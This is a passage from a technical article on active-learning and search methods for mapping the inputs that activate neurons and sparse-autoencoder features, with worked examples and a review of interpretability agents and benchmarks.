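| B | **7** | **10** | **6** | 1 | 1 |
| C | **3** | **6** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | **0** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The search starts at C1, measures the cells next to it and moves to the best one, B1. From there it moves to B2, finds that all the neighbours are lower, and stops. It finds the true peak after measuring eight cells, a third of the grid.

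With a threshold of 5, the activating set contains ten inputs. The search has found six of them but has not measured the four in the lower right corner. The measured cells are also unrepresentative of the whole surface, since they average 5.75 and the full grid averages 4.16.

A second search from C5 would climb to E5 and find all four missing inputs on the way. The 9 at E5 is only a local maximum, so someone looking for the peak would discard this result, but it is the most useful result for mapping the activating set.

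Bayesian optimisation explores more than this simple climb, but it also stops sampling a region once the surrogate predicts that nothing there will beat the best score. Mapping the surface or the set therefore requires a different acquisition function.

### Stimuli that reveal the most about a neuron

Jeremy Lewi, Robert Butera and Liam Paninski published an influential design for this purpose in 2009. They assumed that a neuron computes a weighted sum of the stimulus's components, w · x, and converts it into a firing rate through a fixed function. The unknown is the list of weights w. After each response, the algorithm updates a Gaussian distribution over w, with covariance matrix C, and presents the stimulus whose response should reveal the most about w:

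I(x) = H(w) − E[H(w | r, x)].

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average E runs over the responses r that the model considers possible. In the simplest case, where the response is w · x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_n², the formula becomes

I(x) = ½ log₂(1 + xᵀCx / σ_n²).

Suppose a stimulus has two components and a total energy of 1, the noise variance is 1, and the variances of the two weights are 4 and 1. A stimulus with only the first component yields 1.16 bits of information, and one with only the second yields 0.5 bits. The algorithm therefore presents the first, even if its weight is probably close to zero and the neuron will hardly respond. A peak search would instead make the stimulus resemble the current estimate of w. For a spiking neuron, the information also depends on the predicted firing rate, because the noise varies with that rate.

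The calculation time grows only with the square of the number of stimulus components, so the method is fast enough to run between stimuli. DiMattina and Zhang (2013) report that in a later test on songbird auditory neurons, stimuli chosen this way gave accurate estimates from far fewer samples than stimuli chosen without regard to the responses. At that time, nobody had yet used the method in a live experiment. In *Efficient sampling-based Bayesian Active Learning for synaptic characterization*, Gontier, Surace and colleagues (2023) present a version fast enough for real-time experiments and apply it to a model of a chemical synapse.

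Choosing informative stimuli can save time and also distinguish between models that fit the responses to random stimuli equally well. DiMattina and Zhang describe a small network in which a hidden unit has an input weight w and an output weight v. If random stimuli drive the unit only over a range where its output grows roughly as the square of its input, the response to a stimulus x is roughly v(wx)² = vw²x². The pairs w = 1, v = 4 and w = 2, v = 1 then fit equally well, however many of these stimuli are used, and distinguishing them requires stimuli that push the unit beyond this range.

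### Firing-rate maps

A weighted sum followed by a fixed function can represent only simple surfaces. Park, Horwitz and Pillow (2011), in *Active learning of neural response functions with Gaussian processes*, allow any smooth shape by placing a Gaussian process on a hidden function f and converting it into a firing rate:

rate = g(f(x)), with g(f) = log(1 + e^f).

The function g keeps the rate positive. The spike count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. After every response, the computer refits the model and presents the stimulus with the largest

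γ(x) = g′(f(x)) σ(x),

where σ(x) is the uncertainty about f, and the slope g′ converts it into uncertainty about the firing rate. The slope is 0.95 where f = 3 and 0.05 where f = −3. With equal uncertainty about f, the first stimulus therefore gets 20 times the weight of the second. The design spends little time on stimuli that it expects to leave the neuron almost silent, because the rate there is close to zero whatever the exact value of f.

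In a simulation with one stimulus parameter, this rule had about half the error of random sampling after 20 measurements. Park and colleagues also applied it to real responses, recorded from a colour-sensitive neuron in a macaque's primary visual cortex, to 677 stimuli. The map estimated from 150 stimuli chosen by the rule was nearly identical to the map from all 677. The recording was made before the method existed, so the algorithm could choose only from stimuli the monkey had already seen, and the reduction in measurements is an estimate from one neuron. A follow-up, *Bayesian Active Learning of Neural Firing Rate Maps with Transformed Gaussian Process Priors*, examines how the choice of prior and the definition of a useful measurement affect which stimuli the method selects.

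The Poisson model matters here because the uncertainty of an ordinary Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters does not depend on the measured scores. A rule that always measures at the most uncertain point would therefore produce the same list of stimuli for every neuron, which could be written before the experiment. Jarl, Bånkestad and colleagues (2026) call this fact underappreciated in *Observation-dependent Bayesian active learning via input-warped Gaussian processes*. They stretch or compress parts of the input space according to how much the observed responses vary there, so that the measurements influence which stimulus is tested next.

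### Measuring near the threshold

For the activating set, the useful measurements are at inputs that could lie on either side of the threshold. Level-set estimation is the name for designs that look for them. A widely used rule is the straddle, which Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, give as

a(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |m(x) − c|.

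The surrogate's 95% interval runs from m − 1.96σ to m + 1.96σ. The value of a(x) is positive if this interval contains the threshold, and largest if the interval extends far beyond the threshold on both sides.

Suppose that the best score so far is 10, the threshold is 5, and a surrogate makes these predictions for three untested inputs:

| Input | m | σ | Expected improvement | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
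| P | 9.5 | 1.0 | **0.20** | −2.54 |
| Q | 5.2 | 1.5 | below 0.001 | **2.74** |
| R | 1.0 | **2.5** | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

A search for the peak measures P next. The straddle rule measures Q instead, because P is already almost certain to be in the activating set. A design that maps the whole surface by reducing the largest uncertainty measures R.

After each measurement, the program places each input x in the set if m − βσ > c, outside the set if m + βσ < c, and leaves it undecided otherwise, where β sets how certain the decision must be. An input whose true score is almost exactly c may stay undecided however often the experimenter measures it, and a poorly designed selection rule keeps choosing it. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, avoid this with a margin of width ε around the threshold. Once the surrogate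 places a score within the margin with enough certainty, the program labels that input too close to call and turns to other inputs.

They use the same idea to decide when to stop. For each input, let r(x) be the smallest of three probabilities: that the score is above c, that it is below c, and that it is outside the margin. If the sum of r(x) over all the inputs is at most 0.05, then the whole classification is correct, apart from the permitted margin, with a probability of at least 95%. The result also limits the F-score, a measure that combines how many of the selected inputs belong in the set with how many members of the set the program selected:

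F ≥ 2|H| / (2|H| + |U|).

|H| is the number of inputs placed in the set and |U| the number too close to call. With 40 in the set and 10 too close to call, F is at least 0.89. In their tests, which included data on the quality of silicon ingots, the method was about as accurate as earlier ones, so its advantage lies in knowing when to stop.

The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process describes the surface correctly. It also becomes harder to get as the list of inputs grows, because the sum includes every input. For 100 inputs, r(x) must average no more than 0.0005, and for a million prompts, no more than 0.00000005.

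Sparse features are also difficult to map because their activations can jump. Some sparse autoencoders set every activation below a learned minimum to zero, so a feature can go from 0 to 3 with no values in between. If the threshold is 1, no input has an activation of exactly 1, but the set of activating inputs still has a sharp boundary. A smooth Gaussian process blurs the jump and puts the boundary in the wrong place. Betti and colleagues therefore replace the surrogate for the score with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates inputs above the threshold from those below. Their search then follows the estimated boundary and measures new inputs where few have been tested. In simulations with sudden jumps, this generally needed fewer evaluations than other adaptive methods. But the method still needs a space with sensible distances between inputs, and prompts don't have one.

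### Searching a corpus

Interpretability researchers mostly avoid the problem of distances by scanning a corpus for activating examples. One pass finds examples for all the features, in text that people wrote. Because the corpus is a sample of ordinary text, the scan also shows how often each feature is active, which no search for strong inputs can do.

After a scan, researchers commonly look only at the texts with the highest activations, so they find the feature's strongest trigger but can miss the others. In the earlier example of a feature with two triggers, contracts activated the feature most strongly but recipes accounted for 99% of its activations. The top 20 texts would all be contracts. A random sample of 20 activating texts would almost certainly include recipes, with no extra work.

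A corpus can still miss rare triggers. If a scan of n independent texts finds no example, the 95% upper confidence bound on the trigger's true frequency is about 3/n. For a scan of 100 million tokens, roughly treating each token as an independent draw, the bound is 3 in 100 million. A trigger that frequent could appear 30 times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens a day. The text in a corpus may also differ from what users type.

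A full scan is wasteful for studying only a few features. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead test every token in the vocabulary in a very short context, such as "The" followed by the token. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens needs 256,000 short runs. This method covers odd tokens that a corpus rarely contains, but it cannot detect a feature that needs a longer context. Even testing every pair of tokens would take about 66 billion runs.

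In a comparison of the two sources of evidence on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, an AI agent developed explanations from each. Explanations based on corpus examples scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after revision, while those based on the vocabulary test scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision. Single tokens are thus enough to start explaining many features, though the agent could also change the surrounding text during its revisions.

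### Estimating how often a rare response occurs

Sometimes the size of the activating set A matters more than its contents. Let p be the distribution of inputs that a model will receive. The probability that an input from p falls in A is the average of 1_A(x), which equals one if x is in A and zero otherwise. For common responses, we can estimate this probability by drawing inputs from p and counting how many fall in A. But for a response that occurs once in a million inputs, it takes about 100 million draws to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true frequency.

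Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models and asked how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token, with true frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One of their approaches is importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution q that produces the response much more often, and corrects for the difference:

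P(A) = E_p[1_A(x)] = E_q[1_A(x) p(x)/q(x)].

Importance sampling gives an input a weight of one thousandth if q makes it a thousand times as likely as p does. Wu and Hilton used gradients to shift q towards tokens that make the output more likely, much as prompt searches use gradients to shortlist token swaps. Their other approach, which needs no example of the output, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates into the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than simple counting.

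The same formula works if A is the activating set of a feature, but the distribution q has to cover the whole set. For the feature that responds to contracts and recipes, if the search always ended in contracts, q would cover only contracts. Because recipes are 100 times as common, the estimate would be about 100 times too low, yet it would look precise because the sampled contracts would give similar values.

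*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates differently. The researchers estimate the probability that the model responds undesirably to each prompt in a test set, then measure how the largest of these probabilities grow as the set gets bigger. Extending this trend predicted the largest probabilities in sets up to a thousand times as large. This helps a developer who can test thousands of prompts before release but expects millions afterwards. This method too would miss a kind of prompt that is absent from the test set and doesn't follow the trend.

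### Agents that test their own explanations

Since 2025, researchers have built agents that combine corpus evidence with new inputs. A language model reads some activating examples and proposes an explanation of the feature. It then writes texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and similar texts that should not. It measures the activations and revises the explanation. SAGE (2025) was an early agent of this kind for sparse autoencoder features.

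*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, an agent that keeps several competing explanations of what activates a feature. It tests each explanation with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, then ranks the explanations on seven measures. For one feature, the initial explanation was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that texts had to be in informal French to activate it.

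After up to four rounds, one of the revised explanations ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the improvement, because up to four revised explanations competed with a single original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time, or less often if the revised ones were similar to one another. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report that most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, when fewer explanations were competing, so some of the improvement is probably real. Comparing the original directly with the final explanation, on texts that neither had influenced, would show whether it is.

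DAFI, the agent of Liu and colleagues, explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. For the input side it computes

Act = share of the texts covered by the explanation that activate the feature

Bnd = share of the near misses that leave it inactive

and takes their harmonic mean, 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd). An explanation that is too narrow to include many near misses, with Act = 1 and Bnd = 0.5, scores 0.67. On 100 features DAFI averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, while using slightly fewer tokens. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, reached 94.0% on a smaller set of 25 features but used almost 18 times as many tokens per feature. DAFI also found that for 71% of the features it could explain reliably at both ends, the inputs that activated the feature and the outputs it promoted differed in meaning.

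Neither Act nor Bnd measures how much of the activating set an explanation covers. If DAFI explained the two-trigger feature as "legal contracts", every contract would activate it and other legal documents would not, so the explanation could score 100% without the agent testing a recipe. Checking for missed triggers requires texts chosen independently of the explanation, such as a random sample of the corpus texts that activate the feature. FeatureExplainer reports several meanings if different explanations fit about equally well, as it did for a feature whose candidates included computer code with equations and medical research. But it can only compare explanations it has generated.

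*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the reverse task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which features they activate. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each of the benchmark's 20 concepts.

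| Measure | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

A different agent was best on each measure. On separation, the best agent's feature was more active on a text about the concept than on a control text about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' features. The gap between the best agent and the experts was much larger on steering. The agents designed sensible contrasts, such as English texts about Portuguese, but often misread the measurements. They also struggled to separate a concept from the format it usually appears in.

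### How far to trust an agent's results

Agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* have to match experts, a kind of comparison with known problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains what individual parts of a language model do in tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name. They compared its explanations with researchers' published explanations for six tasks. The agent seemed competitive, but so did a single call to the same model with a fixed set of experimental results. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per part, but designing its own experiments brought no consistent benefit.

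Some of the published explanations were doubtful too. Researchers had described one part as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour would lose points. Claude had also apparently memorised the published findings for at least one task, so it could give the expected answer without working it out from the experiments.

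Their agent studied parts of a network rather than searching for inputs, but similar problems could affect the feature benchmarks. The expert features in *SAEScientist-Bench* come from Neuronpedia, a public library that a model may have seen in training. Tan and colleagues blocked internet access during the tests, but a model could still use what it remembers from training. DAFI's input score is less exposed to this problem because it depends on measured activations rather than agreement with an expert.

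The agents have one clear advantage over the adaptive designs from neuroscience, which is that a language model can propose "informal French" as a property worth testing, whereas a Gaussian process can only work with properties that somebody has already measured. DiMattina and Zhang describe a formal version of the agents' next step, choosing a stimulus that is expected to reduce uncertainty about which of several models is correct. Suppose two explanations of a feature, "recipes" and "anything about food", are equally likely. A recipe should activate the feature under both, so testing one would not help distinguish them. Testing a restaurant review that has a 10% chance of activating the feature under the first explanation and a 90% chance under the second would provide an expected 0.53 bits of information about which is correct.

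The agents choose such contrasts by judgement, without assigning probabilities to the explanations. They stop when a score passes a fixed threshold, their rounds run out or they are satisfied. A high score on a small test can be misleading. If 12 out of 12 texts activate a feature, the explanation could still fail on up to 22% of similar texts, with 95% confidence, and that bound holds only if the agent drew the texts at random. A level-set design would keep testing until the remaining uncertainty was small, but only within a predefined space.

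### Describing a feature without searching for inputs

Some methods describe a pattern without searching for inputs that activate it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* translates lists of activations into words. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a feature's direction to the activations of a language model and trains the model's later layers to write an explanation of that feature. Once trained, the model can explain a new feature without any examples of inputs that activate it.

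For the largest model tested, Gemma 3 27B, the explanations agreed with good corpus-based ones for 56% of features in an early layer and about 25% in a late one. The method takes little enough compute to apply to every feature in a large dictionary. But its training explanations came from the texts that activated each feature most, so a model that learned from them perfectly would also label the two-trigger feature a contract feature.
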